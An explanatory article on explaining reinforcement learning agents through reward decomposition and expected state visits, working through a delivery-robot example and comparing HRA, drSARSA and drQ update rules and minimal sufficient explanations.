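# Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Reward Components and by Expected State Visits

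## What a single value hides

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to act so that it collects as much reward as possible. Researchers have applied it to board games, robots and traffic lights. In each situation, many of these agents give every available action a single number, which estimates all the reward that will follow, and take the action with the highest number.

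An agent can easily choose between actions by comparing their values, but a single value explains little because it combines every good and bad thing that might happen afterwards. One way to explain the value is to split it by kind of reward, such as deliveries and fuel. Another is to list the situations the agent should expect to pass through, and how often. The two methods are closely related because both add up the same table of numbers, in a different order.

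### A robot with two routes

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, the rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where γ is 0.99, a reward of 1.0 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Murphy also interprets γ as the probability that the run continues at each step, with a 1 − γ chance that it stops.

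In this example, a delivery robot starts at a loading bay, S, and has to reach a depot. Its only decision is at S, where it chooses between a road and a bridge. The road passes through R1 and R2 and always leads to Depot. The bridge is shorter, with a single stretch, B, but from B the robot reaches Depot with probability 0.8 and slides into Ditch with probability 0.2. The run ends at Depot or Ditch. The robot receives a reward on arriving in each of these states: +10 at Depot for the delivery, −20 at Ditch for damage, and −1 each at R1, R2 and B for fuel. The discount factor is 0.9.

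The score that the agent gives an action is its Q-value: the expected discounted future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. With rewards paid on arrival,

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} R(s_{t+1}) \,\middle|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\right]$$

"Expected" means averaged over the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities, and this is usually all people mean when they say an agent expects something. For the road, the sum is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. For the bridge, it is −1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20) = 2.6, so the robot takes the road.

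Nobody could work out the reason from 6.2 and 2.6 alone. Suppose the bridge were perfectly safe but very steep, so that B cost 6.4 in fuel and always led on to Depot. Its Q-value would be −6.4 + 0.9 × 10, which is again 2.6. An operator who sees only the two scores cannot tell whether the bridge is dangerous, which might call for a guard rail, or steep, which might call for a bigger battery. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, call the Q-value a bottleneck because it measures how good an action is without capturing how or why the agent came to that figure.

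### Value as visits times reward

What the Q-value throws away is easiest to see by rebuilding it from its parts. The main part is the discounted occupancy: the expected number of future visits to a state, with later visits weighted less by the discount factor. For a state $x$,

$$M^{\pi}(s,a,x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, \mathbb{1}[s_{t+1}=x] \,\middle|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\right]$$

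where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[s_{t+1}=x]$ is 1 if the agent is in $x$ at that step and 0 otherwise. The next state therefore has weight 1, the one after it weight γ, and so on.

At any step the agent is in exactly one state. The reward at that step, $R(s_{t+1})$, is therefore the same thing as $\sum_x \mathbb{1}[s_{t+1}=x]\,R(x)$, a sum over all states in which every term but one is zero. Put this into the definition of the Q-value. There are now two sums, one over time and one over states, and their order does not matter so long as there are finitely many states, the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. Do the sum over time first. $R(x)$ does not depend on time, so it comes out in front, and what remains inside is exactly the discounted occupancy:

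$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{x} M^{\pi}(s,a,x)\,R(x)$$

A Q-value is the sum, over future states, of the agent's expected discounted visits to each state times the reward for being there.

| State | Reward | Type of reward | Occupancy by road | Occupancy by bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | −1 | fuel | 1 | 0 |
| R2 | −1 | fuel | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | −1 | fuel | 0 | 1 |
| Depot | +10 | delivery | 0.81 | 0.72 |
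| Ditch | −20 | damage | 0 | 0.18 |

Multiplying each occupancy by its reward and summing each column gives 6.2 and 2.6 again, but the columns also show the expected visits to the ditch. The steep, safe bridge would have a different column (Depot 0.9, Ditch 0) but the same total.

Each of these occupancies combines how likely a visit is with how soon it comes. The road always reaches Depot, but only at the third step, so its occupancy there is 0.81. The bridge reaches Depot one step sooner, but only four times in five, so its occupancy is 0.72. The occupancies differ by only 0.09, although the chances of delivery differ by 20 percentage points. Likewise, the bridge's 0.18 for an accident is a 0.2 chance discounted by one step.

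Now suppose that the reward is itself a sum of named parts, or components, so that $R(x)=\sum_c R_c(x)$. Then

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{x}\sum_{c} M^{\pi}(s,a,x)\,R_c(x)$$

This is a grid with a row for every state and a column for every component, and the Q-value is the total of all its cells. Summing each column gives one subtotal per component. Reward decomposition learns those subtotals directly, and a reward difference explanation compares them between two actions. Summing each row gives one subtotal per state. Belief maps record the occupancies behind the row subtotals, and when there are too many states to list, successor features do much the same for chosen features of states. Yau and colleagues note that a designer can split a Q-value by state and by type of reward at once, and see which reward the agent anticipates where. In the robot's case, each state has a reward in only one component,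 so each row has a single filled cell. If there were also a parking charge at Depot, its row would have two filled cells.

Murphy points out that, once the occupancies are known, the identity gives the value of the same behaviour under any other reward, because the occupancies depend on the policy and the environment's dynamics but not on the rewards. If the damage from the ditch fell from 20 to 10, the bridge's value would be −1 + 7.2 − 1.8 = 4.4, with no new learning. This holds only while the policy stays fixed. In a larger problem, a new reward would usually change what the agent does next, which would change the occupancies too.

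A more serious caveat is that the identity holds only for exact Q-values, and a trained agent has only estimates, which can be wrong in ways that match no real future. Yau and colleagues list several causes, including differences between the training and test environments, systematic biases in the learning method, and replay buffers (stores of past experience from which the agent learns repeatedly). The occupancies implied by the agent's Q-values can therefore differ from those of the path it will really take, and an explanation of why the agent chose as it did presumably needs the implied ones.

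### Conventions that change the numbers

Published occupancies are not always comparable, because authors start counting at different moments. Murphy gives the next state weight 1, and *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) explicitly does the same. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) counts the current state first. Under that convention, S has occupancy 1, R1 has 0.9, R2 has 0.81 and Depot has 0.729. With the same rewards, the road's value is 5.58 and the bridge's is 2.34. Both values are 0.9 times what they are under Murphy's convention, so the ranking doesn't change.

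Yau and colleagues also start from the present, but they count pairs of a state and an action, and assume that the reward is a fixed function of the pair. This assumption fails in the bridge example, where driving on from B gives a reward of +10 on some runs and −20 on others. Using the average, 4, would again hide the ditch in a single number, whereas counting arrivals keeps Depot and Ditch separate.

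The other difference is scale. Some papers, including *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), multiply every occupancy by 1 − γ, which turns expected visits into shares of discounted time that add up to 1. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly describes occupancy as a relative frequency. With γ at 0.9, the road's figures become 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. They add up to 0.271 because the robot's run ends at the depot, and the other 0.729 covers the time after the delivery. On this scale, the Q-value is the sum of occupancy times reward, divided by 1 − γ.

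### Rollouts, facts and foils

Running an agent can also show where it is heading. A rollout is a simulated run from a given state, and the average of the discounted visit counts over many rollouts approaches the discounted occupancy. A few rollouts can miss important outcomes. With ten runs over the bridge, there is about an 11% chance (0.8 to the tenth power) that none of them reaches the ditch.

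*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents an early method based on rollouts. It starts from the observation that people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. For example, "Why did the robot take the road?" tends to mean "Why the road rather than the bridge?" What happened is called the fact, the alternative is the foil, and an answer that compares the two is a contrastive explanation. Whether an answer is good depends on the foil. "Because the depot gives a reward of 10" explains why the robot did not stay in its bay, but it explains very little about why the robot did not take the bridge, since the bridge usually leads to the depot too.

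In their method, the fact is the agent's learned policy, or part of it, and the foil is a policy built from the user's question. They simulate both from the same state and report the differences. When an action's outcome is uncertain, they suggest either following the most probable transition at each step or building a full chain of possible states. For the robot, the first option would mislead the user. The most probable path over the bridge is S, B, Depot, which omits the ditch, so a user comparing it with the road would see a shorter trip to the same place and conclude that the robot had made a mistake. The occupancies avoid this problem because they weight the unlikely branch by its probability.

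### What the agent expects and what it attends to

All of this concerns the future, but a good deal of work on explaining reinforcement learning is about which parts of the agent's current observation made it act as it did. The best-known tool is the saliency map, a heat map laid over an image to mark the pixels that mattered most to the choice. One way to make one is to blur a small patch of the image, measure how much the agent's policy changes, and repeat this across the image. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reproduces an example from the game Ms. Pac-Man in which the agent moves right. The map marks Ms. Pac-Man and the pills along her path, but not the icon for the remaining life.

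A viewer will probably conclude that the agent is going for the pills. That may be correct, but the viewer has inferred the purpose, since the map doesn't predict pills eaten or lives lost. If the delivery robot had a camera, a saliency map might well highlight the bridge, and it could do so equally for the dangerous bridge and the steep one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey with the same title, reports the criticism that saliency is insufficient for explaining these agents because the conclusions people draw from it are highly subjective. Most of the claims in the papers it reviewed were stories that researchers either made up after looking at the map or already held and then checked against it.

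Input explanations can still be useful. If the robot avoids the bridge because of a smudge on its lens, a saliency map might reveal the smudge, while a table of expected visits would list the ditch but not the smudge.

Saulières surveys papers published up to 2024. Among methods that explain a single choice of action, 54 works explain it by features of the input, 32 of them with saliency maps, and only 31 explain it by expected outcomes of any kind. Of these 31, Saulières lists 16 that explain by future states (17 in one sentence of the survey), 10 by reward, 5 by sequences of states and actions, and 1 by the further actions that a choice opens up. Two works appear under two headings each. Eight of the ten reward works use reward decomposition.

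The count of 16 for states is loose, since few of those works report anything like a discounted occupancy. Five use causal models of how an action affects the state, and four give the probability of reaching a certain state or kind of state. Another, by Tsuchiya and colleagues (2023), trains extra networks to estimate a separate Q-value for each type of state, which is close to reward decomposition. Belief maps do record occupancies, but they are counted among the five sequence works. Other surveys group the methods differently. Milani and colleagues put belief maps and reward decomposition in one category, for explanations that draw on the training process or on parts of the MDP. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by whether they explain the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task.

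Of the 238 papers in Saulières's survey that fall directly within explainable reinforcement learning, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method in the field.

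## Learning a separate value for each type of reward

For the delivery robot, the table of occupancies was enough to split the road's 6.2 into 8.1 for the delivery and −1.9 for fuel, and the bridge's 2.6 into 7.2 for the delivery, −1 for fuel and −3.6 for damage. Larger problems don't come with such a table, so the agent has to learn the subtotals from experience. It learns a Q-value $Q_c(s,a)$ for each component $c$ and takes the action whose Q-values have the largest sum.

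The most obvious way to learn a separate value for each type of reward works well in some games, but the learned values can describe a future that the agent cannot reach.

### From faster learning to explanation

Ordinary Q-learning updates one Q-value after each step. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$, Q-learning moves $Q(s,a)$ a little way towards a target of $r$ plus γ times the highest Q-value available in $s'$. Sarsa instead uses the Q-value of the action that the agent actually takes in $s'$. That may not be the greedy action, the one with the highest Q-value, because a learning agent has to explore. Under the common ε-greedy scheme, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy action. Q-learning estimates the value of the greedy policy even while the agent explores, whereas Sarsa estimates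 the value of the exploring policy, including its random moves.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed building a complex agent from simpler subagents, each with its own reward function. Every subagent sends its Q-values for all the actions to a central arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest sum. They showed that the full agent reaches a globally optimal policy if each subagent learns by Sarsa, but behaves suboptimally if each runs its own Q-learning.

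Fourteen years later, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) used separate Q-learners anyway in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, because they were willing to give up optimality for faster learning. Their method, HRA, is a network with one output head per reward component. A component such as "points from this particular pellet" depends on only a few features of the game, so its value is much easier to learn than the value of the total reward. In Ms. Pac-Man, they gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own component. Their agent scored 25,304 points from the standard start, against 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier method.

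The HRA paper acknowledges that the sum of HRA's separate optimal values is "generally not consistent", meaning that an agent that acts on it may not be optimal. In a smaller fruit-collecting task, HRA did best when each head learned the value of moving at random. Those values do add up to a true Q-value, but it is the Q-value of an agent that moves at random. The Ms. Pac-Man agent also used random-movement values, so anyone who read its component values as a forecast would badly misjudge what it was about to do.

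Erwig, Fern and colleagues introduced explanation as a goal in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. They noticed that Russell and Zimdars's problem becomes one of explanation if each subagent represents a type of reward, and they reused the Sarsa approach. In 2019, some of the same researchers published *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues), which most later papers cite. They examined whether each component's value is correct, which hardly matters to someone who only wants a high score.

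### Three update rules

All three methods that Juozapaitis and colleagues compare use the same update, with a learning rate α between 0 and 1:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a')\right]$$

They differ only in the next action, $a'$.

| Method | Next action $a'$ in the update for component $c$ | Whose future $Q_c$ describes |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | the best action for $c$ alone, $\arg\max_a Q_c(s',a)$ | a separate policy for each component |
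| drSARSA | the action the agent actually takes in $s'$ | the exploring policy |
| drQ | the best action for the sum, $\arg\max_a \sum_k Q_k(s',a)$ | the agent's greedy policy |

The prefix "dr" stands for "decomposed reward". HRA can overestimate a state's value because it computes the value for each reward type from the best action for that type alone. Suppose a state $x$ has two actions, both of which end the run, and one gives a reward of 1 of type A while the other gives 1 of type B. The agent can get only 1 in total, but HRA's A and B heads each value $x$ at 1, for a sum of 2. The summed values of the actions in $x$ are still correct, at 1 each, but the error affects the agent's choice one step earlier. With γ at 0.9, HRA values a move into $x$ at 1.8 instead of 0.9, so the agent would choose that move over a certain reward of 1.5.

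Now let the agent also stay put in $x$ for no reward. Each head gives waiting a value of 0.9, since it can always collect its own reward afterwards, so waiting totals 1.8. Each of the other two actions totals 1, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call such a state an attractor. They tested agents in Pac-Boy, a maze game with 75 possible fruit positions and two ghosts. With γ at 0.9 and HRA's rule, Pac-Boy went to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close. Lowering γ to 0.4 fixed this by making waiting less valuable, but it also made the agent short-sighted, and it did badly when the rewards were noisy. The rule they call empathic, which matches drQ's, came close to the optimum with γ at 0.9.

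The delivery robot shows how all three rules fare on the same problem. Suppose it starts at a gate, one step before the loading bay, and earns nothing for that step. Its greedy policy is to take the road. For the move from the gate to the bay, each rule would eventually learn these values:

| Component | HRA | drSARSA (ε = 0.1) | drQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | −0.90 | −1.67 | −1.71 |
| Delivery | 7.29 | 7.25 | 7.29 |
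| Damage | 0 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Total | 6.39 | 5.42 | 5.58 |

Only drQ's column describes what the trained robot will do. HRA's column combines the bridge's low fuel use with the road's certain delivery, and no route offers both. The drSARSA column includes a small penalty for damage, because the robot strays onto the bridge one time in twenty during training. Juozapaitis and colleagues object to drSARSA for this reason, since people usually switch exploration off after training. Lowering ε doesn't solve the problem, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent has to try those actions to learn their values.

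HRA's explanations accurately reflect what drove the agent's choice, since it does add up those numbers and act on the sum, but they are false as predictions. A user who sees "fuel −0.90, delivery 7.29" will naturally expect the robot to incur that fuel penalty and earn that delivery reward, and for an HRA agent there may be no policy that gives both.

### What the drQ theorem guarantees

The sum of drQ's component Q-values follows ordinary Q-learning. Adding the targets over all components gives $r + \gamma \max_a \sum_k Q_k(s',a)$, the usual target for the summed Q-value, so the usual Q-learning proofs apply. Laroche and colleagues had already shown that the rule's fixed point, summed over components, is the optimal value function, provided that every component's learner observes the full state.

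Juozapaitis and colleagues go further, with a theorem that each $Q_c(s,a)$ converges with probability 1 to component $c$'s true value under the optimal policy. The theorem applies to a finite MDP with a table of values, under the standard conditions for Q-learning. The agent must update every state-action pair infinitely often, and the learning rates for each pair must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. Roughly, the steps have to stay large enough to correct any early error and shrink fast enough for noise to average out.

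The components need their own proof because the standard one relies on each update being a contraction, a mapping that always brings two different sets of estimates closer together. The update for a single drQ component is not a contraction early in learning, because its target depends on an action that the other components help to choose. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that it becomes one after a finite number of updates, and that its fixed point is the correct component value.

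They state the result for "the optimal policy" and do not discuss ties. Two optimal policies must have the same total value, but they can differ in every component. If the ditch carried no penalty, the road and the bridge would both be worth exactly 6.2. The road would still earn 8.1 for delivery and lose 1.9 to fuel, while the bridge would earn 7.2 and lose 1. At the gate, the delivery component would be 7.29 if the robot later takes the road and 6.48 if it takes the bridge, with a total of 5.58 either way. The delivery component therefore has no single correct value until we specify how the robot breaks the tie.

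A fixed tie-breaking rule, such as "prefer the road", helps only when the learned totals are exactly equal, which they rarely are during training. When rewards are random, small errors can keep changing which total is ahead, and the components at earlier states may drift between the two accounts without settling. The contraction argument seems to need the greedy action to eventually stop changing, which is easy to show only when the best action beats the rest by a definite margin. *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020), which addresses a different question, makes this step explicit by assuming a unique optimal policy and using the smallest gap between optimal and non-optimal actions to hold the greedy policy fixed. It is safest to read the drQ theorem with the same assumption.

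Near-ties also cause trouble in practice. If the total values of two routes differ by 0.01, a tiny change in the estimates can switch which route the agent chooses. The predicted fuel and delivery values would then shift sharply, while the total would barely change. Two agents from separate training runs could therefore give quite different explanations, each accurate for its own agent.

### The deep version and CliffWorld

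When there are too many states for a table, Juozapaitis and colleagues replace it with neural networks, one for each component, which may share their early layers. Their drDQN adapts DQN, the standard neural-network form of Q-learning. The agent draws a random batch of $k$ past steps from its replay buffer and adjusts each component's parameters $\theta_c$ to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta_c)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(r_{c,i}+\gamma\, Q_c(s'_i,a_i^{+};\theta'_c)-Q_c(s_i,a_i;\theta_c)\Big)^2$$

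where

$$a_i^{+}=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_{c}Q_c(s'_i,a';\theta'_c)$$

Here $\theta'_c$ is an older copy of the parameters, which the algorithm updates only occasionally so that the target does not change at every step. If $s'_i$ ends the run, the target is $r_{c,i}$ alone. Every component uses the same action $a_i^{+}$. Replacing it with each component's own best action gives the deep version of HRA, and drawing it from the ε-greedy policy gives drDSARSA. The convergence theorem covers only the tabular version, so experiments are needed to check whether the networks learn correct components.

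The paper uses CliffWorld because the grid is small enough to solve exactly. Its four reward components are cliff (−10), monster, gold (+10) and treasure (+1 for the upper one and +15 for the lower one). The agent moves north, south, east or west, and a run ends at a cliff, a monster or a treasure. The best policy goes around the cliffs and along them to the lower treasure, avoiding the monster. The paper gives the monster's penalty as −2 in the map's caption and −20 in the text. The agent should avoid the monster in either case, so the discrepancy probably doesn't affect the comparison between methods, but reproducing the exact component values would require knowing which figure is right.

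The researchers trained all three deep methods with a separate linear network for each reward component, keeping γ at 0.99 and lowering ε from 0.9 to 0.1. They repeated the training five times and tested the agents on ten games at each checkpoint. On average over the five runs, drDQN and drDSARSA learned the optimal policy, but HRA did not. At each checkpoint, the researchers also used the known rules of the grid to compute the exact component values of the agent's current greedy policy, then measured the average absolute gap between these and the learned values. The gap fell nearly to zero for drDQN and drDSARSA but stayed large for HRA.

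For example, in cell (3,4), directly below a treasure, the correct move is up, but the HRA agent moves right into the wall and stays there until the run times out. Its treasure head gives much the same values as drDQN's, but its gold head predicts extra gold for all three moves that don't end the run. The gold head has learned that the agent could still fetch the gold among the cliffs after bumping into the wall, while the treasure head has learned that it could still take the treasure. This is another case of the attractor problem. If the treasure is the 15-point one, a wasted step lowers the treasure head's value by only 0.15, so even a little predicted gold is enough to keep the agent at the wall. The total value would have shown only that the agent preferred the wall, and the researchers found the reason by looking at the components.

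CliffWorld provides strong evidence against HRA's rule because exact values were available for comparison, but it helps less in choosing between the other two rules. Juozapaitis and colleagues had warned that Sarsa's exploration could lead to counterintuitive explanations, but drDSARSA's component values were close to the exact ones. Perhaps exploration was too rare by the end of training to matter much in this grid. Juozapaitis and colleagues ran the main test in a deterministic world and report similar results for a version with random movement. Their other case study, the spacecraft simulator Lunar Lander, was too large to solve exactly.

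### Actor-critic agents

Q-learning compares every action, which is impractical when an action is a continuous quantity such as the force on a robot's joint. Actor-critic methods instead train one network, the actor, to choose actions that have high values according to a second network, the critic. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) gives a general method for decomposing the critic. The critic has one output per reward component, each trained on its own reward, and the actor is trained to maximize the sum of the outputs. All the outputs are trained using the same next action, the one the actor chooses, which avoids HRA's inconsistency.

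MacGlashan and colleagues' main example is soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds a reward for keeping the policy partly random. They treat this bonus as one more component. A straightforward version of the recipe did noticeably worse than ordinary SAC, for a reason similar to HRA's mistake. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate because learned values tend to be too high. Suppose one critic predicts 8 for delivery and −2 for fuel, and the other predicts 7 and −1. Both total 6, but taking the lower figure for each component gives 7 − 2 = 5. They fixed this by taking all the components from whichever critic has the lower total. They also used CAGrad, a training method that balances the components when learning one interferes with learning another.

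Across eight simulated control tasks, the version with both fixes slightly outperformed SAC on average, though its scores varied more. CAGrad mattered most in Ant, a four-legged walking task, where the decomposed agent without it did worse than every other method. So decomposition need not reduce performance, but adding outputs to the critic was not enough on its own.

They mainly wanted to help engineers find faults. Their influence metric compares the direction in which the full critic pushes the action with the direction it would push if one component were missing. The difference equals the slope of that component's value with respect to the action, times its weight. A component can therefore be large and still have little or no influence if the agent collects about the same amount whatever it does. In a two-legged walking task, the penalty for falling had most of the influence early in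 training, while the agent neither moved forward nor predicted that it would. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 1 during training made the agent walk further early on.

MacGlashan and colleagues warn that component values, like occupancies, hold only for the current policy, so re-weighting them does not show what the agent would learn to do under new priorities. They add that the link between component values and decisions is weaker in methods that improve the policy from observed returns. This applies to PPO, an actor-critic method whose critic usually estimates the values of states rather than actions.

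Researchers have nonetheless begun to split PPO's critic, mostly to improve training. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) uses one critic head for each reward component. *Energy-Efficient Risk-Constrained Adaptive Semantic Communications Under Uncertain Adversarial Threats* (2026) has separate heads for energy, message quality, delay and the risk of unusually bad outcomes. In image generation, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that separate heads beat a single shared one on all three rewards it tested. These heads predict the current policy's future rewards, which makes them closer to drSARSA than to HRA. But they estimate the value of states, not actions, so they don't directly show a user why the agent chose one action over another.

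### Changing the sum after training

Once an agent has separate components, a user can also leave one out of its decisions. Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, multiply each component by a weight, called a mask, before the agent sums them. A weight of 0 removes a component and a negative weight penalises it. Their update is the same as drQ's, except that it uses the masked sum instead of the plain one. They tested it on the card game Coup, in which players can gain an advantage by claiming cards they don't hold. Their agents received 10 for winning and 1 each for a successful lie, a successful challenge, and tricking an opponent into a wrong challenge. Masking the lie component after training made the agents more honest without spoiling their play.

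Keane and colleagues prove that the masked sum converges to the optimal Q-value, but they say the proof does not cover components with a weight of 0. Changing the mask after training also brings back the problem that MacGlashan and colleagues describe. The "win" component was learned on the assumption that the agent would keep lying when lying was advantageous, so once lying is masked, that component may overstate the agent's chances of winning. The mask can still control the agent's behaviour, but the component values no longer explain that behaviour accurately unless the agent relearns them.

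*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits each component further by the step at which its reward arrives. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model reads an agent's reward code and rewrites it as a list of named components, so the designer doesn't have to do this by hand.

HRA's rule was still in use after it was criticized in 2019. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used it to train driving and Pac-Man agents for two user studies, updating each head individually. The researchers chose reward decomposition over saliency maps, arguing that it faithfully represents the agent's decision model. This is true in the narrow sense that the agent acts on the sum of the heads. But each bar that participants saw showed how much of one reward the agent could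 collect if it pursued only that reward from the next step onwards.

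## Explaining a choice by its reward trade-offs

The component values of one action show what the agent expects from that action. To explain why the robot took the road rather than the bridge, the obvious step is to subtract one action's component values from the other's. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the result a reward difference explanation (RDX). For a preferred action $a_1$ and an alternative $a_2$ in state $s$, it has one entry for each component $c$:

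$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive entry is a reason for the choice, a negative entry is a reason against it, and the entries add up to the difference between the two Q-values. For the robot at the loading bay:

| Component | Road | Bridge | Road minus bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 8.1 | 7.2 | +0.9 |
| Fuel | −1.9 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| Damage | 0 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| Total | 6.2 | 2.6 | +3.6 |

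The road uses more fuel, but avoiding the ditch outweighs that. If the bridge were the steep, safe one, the total difference would again be +3.6, but the entries would be −0.9 for delivery, +4.5 for fuel and 0 for damage. An operator who sees the entries can tell which kind of bridge the robot is avoiding.

Because each component value is a sum of occupancies times rewards, each entry is too:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = \sum_x \left[M^{\pi}(s,a_1,x) - M^{\pi}(s,a_2,x)\right]R_c(x)$$

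For instance, the delivery entry is (0.81 − 0.72) × 10. Like the occupancies it is computed from, the entry combines how likely a delivery is with how soon it comes.

### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

Three entries are easy to read, but some agents have many more. OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2 had over ten types of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a two-part minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which keeps only the reasons needed to justify the choice.

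The positive half, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. Let $d$ be the total size of the disadvantages:

$$d=\sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0}|\Delta_c| \qquad\qquad \text{MSX}^{+}=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M| \ \text{ such that } \sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c > d$$

Here $C$ is the set of all components. If several sets are equally small, we take the one with the largest sum. A greedy procedure finds this set by sorting the advantages from largest to smallest and adding them one at a time until their sum exceeds $d$. This works because no $k$ advantages can have a larger sum than the $k$ largest.

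The negative half, MSX⁻, answers the natural follow-up question of why the explanation needs all the reasons in MSX⁺. Let $v$ be the sum of the reasons in MSX⁺ without the smallest one. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs $v$:

$$v=\sum_{c\in \text{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_c-\min_{c\in \text{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_c \qquad\qquad \text{MSX}^{-}=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M| \ \text{ such that } \sum_{c\in M}-\Delta_c > v$$

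If we drop any reason from MSX⁺, the remaining reasons add up to at most $v$, so the disadvantages in MSX⁻ would outweigh them.

The road's only disadvantage compared with the bridge is fuel, so $d$ is 0.9. The largest advantage, damage, is 3.6, which exceeds 0.9, so MSX⁺ contains only "damage". Removing the smallest reason from MSX⁺ therefore leaves it empty, so $v$ is 0 and any disadvantage outweighs it. MSX⁻ is "fuel". The explanation is that the robot took the road because of damage, despite the fuel. It omits delivery, although the delivery entry is as large as the fuel entry.

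Whenever a single advantage is enough, as in this example, $v$ is 0 and MSX⁻ contains the largest disadvantage, however small. If the road used only 0.01 more fuel than the bridge, fuel would still appear as the critical disadvantage. An MSX that lists reward components without their sizes could therefore mislead.

The two halves of the MSX can leave out more reasons when there are more components. Suppose an action has advantages of 5, 4 and 1 and disadvantages of 4, 2 and 0.5. The total disadvantage $d$ is 6.5, so the greedy procedure selects the advantages of 5 and 4, which total 9. Without the 4, the selected advantages would total only 5, which is less than the disadvantages of 4 and 2 combined, so the MSX includes those two disadvantages. It therefore has four reasons instead of six.

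The MSX is sometimes as long as the RDX. If an action has two advantages of 3 and two disadvantages of 2, the MSX needs both advantages to exceed $d$, which is 4, and both disadvantages to exceed $v$, which is 3. Juozapaitis and colleagues say that both halves of the MSX are empty when one action is better in every component, and that this indicates the preferred action dominates. Under their formula, however, MSX⁺ would contain the largest advantage, because $d$ is 0 and the empty set's sum of 0 is not greater than 0. Software has to treat this case separately, and should probably display "better in every respect", because a blank panel looks like a lack of reasons.

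Khan, Poupart and Black proposed a similar explanation in 2009, but they assume the worst case for every reason they leave out, so their explanations tend to be longer.

### Three findings from Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues built an interface in which a user steps through a recorded run, picks two actions at any point and sees the component values, the RDX and the MSX. They tried it on Lunar Lander, a simulator in which a rocket must land on a pad by firing its main, left or right engine, or none. A safe landing gives +100 and a crash −100. Using fuel reduces the reward, and shaping rewards are added to guide learning towards the goal. They split the reward into eight components: crash, safe landing, main-engine fuel, side-engine fuel, and four shaping terms for the rocket's angle, its legs' contact with the ground, its distance from the pad and its speed. The drDQN and drDSARSA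 agents learned to land consistently, while the HRA agent got steadily worse.

The researchers were surprised to find that shaping rewards almost entirely determined the choices of the two successful agents. In one state near the landing pad, where they thought avoiding a crash should matter most, the MSX for firing the main engine rather than doing nothing consisted mainly of the rewards for speed and distance from the pad. They report similar results at other decision points, where the true reward hardly influenced the decisions.

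That is a fair reading of each choice, but it does not show that the agent failed to learn to avoid crashes. An RDX compares two actions for a single step, after which the agent follows its usual policy. A competent agent can usually recover from one idle step and land safely, so the crash entry is close to zero even if the agent would give up a lot of other reward to avoid a crash.

Large shaping entries also deserve attention for a mathematical reason. Suppose the shaping reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is a score for how promising a state is and equals zero once the run ends. The discounted shaping rewards over a whole run then sum to $-\Phi(s)$ for the starting state, whatever the agent does. Shaping of this kind therefore cannot change which policy is best, and its entry in a correct RDX is zero for every pair of actions. A large entry means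 either that the shaping has some other form, and so may be changing what the agent learns, or that the estimates are wrong.

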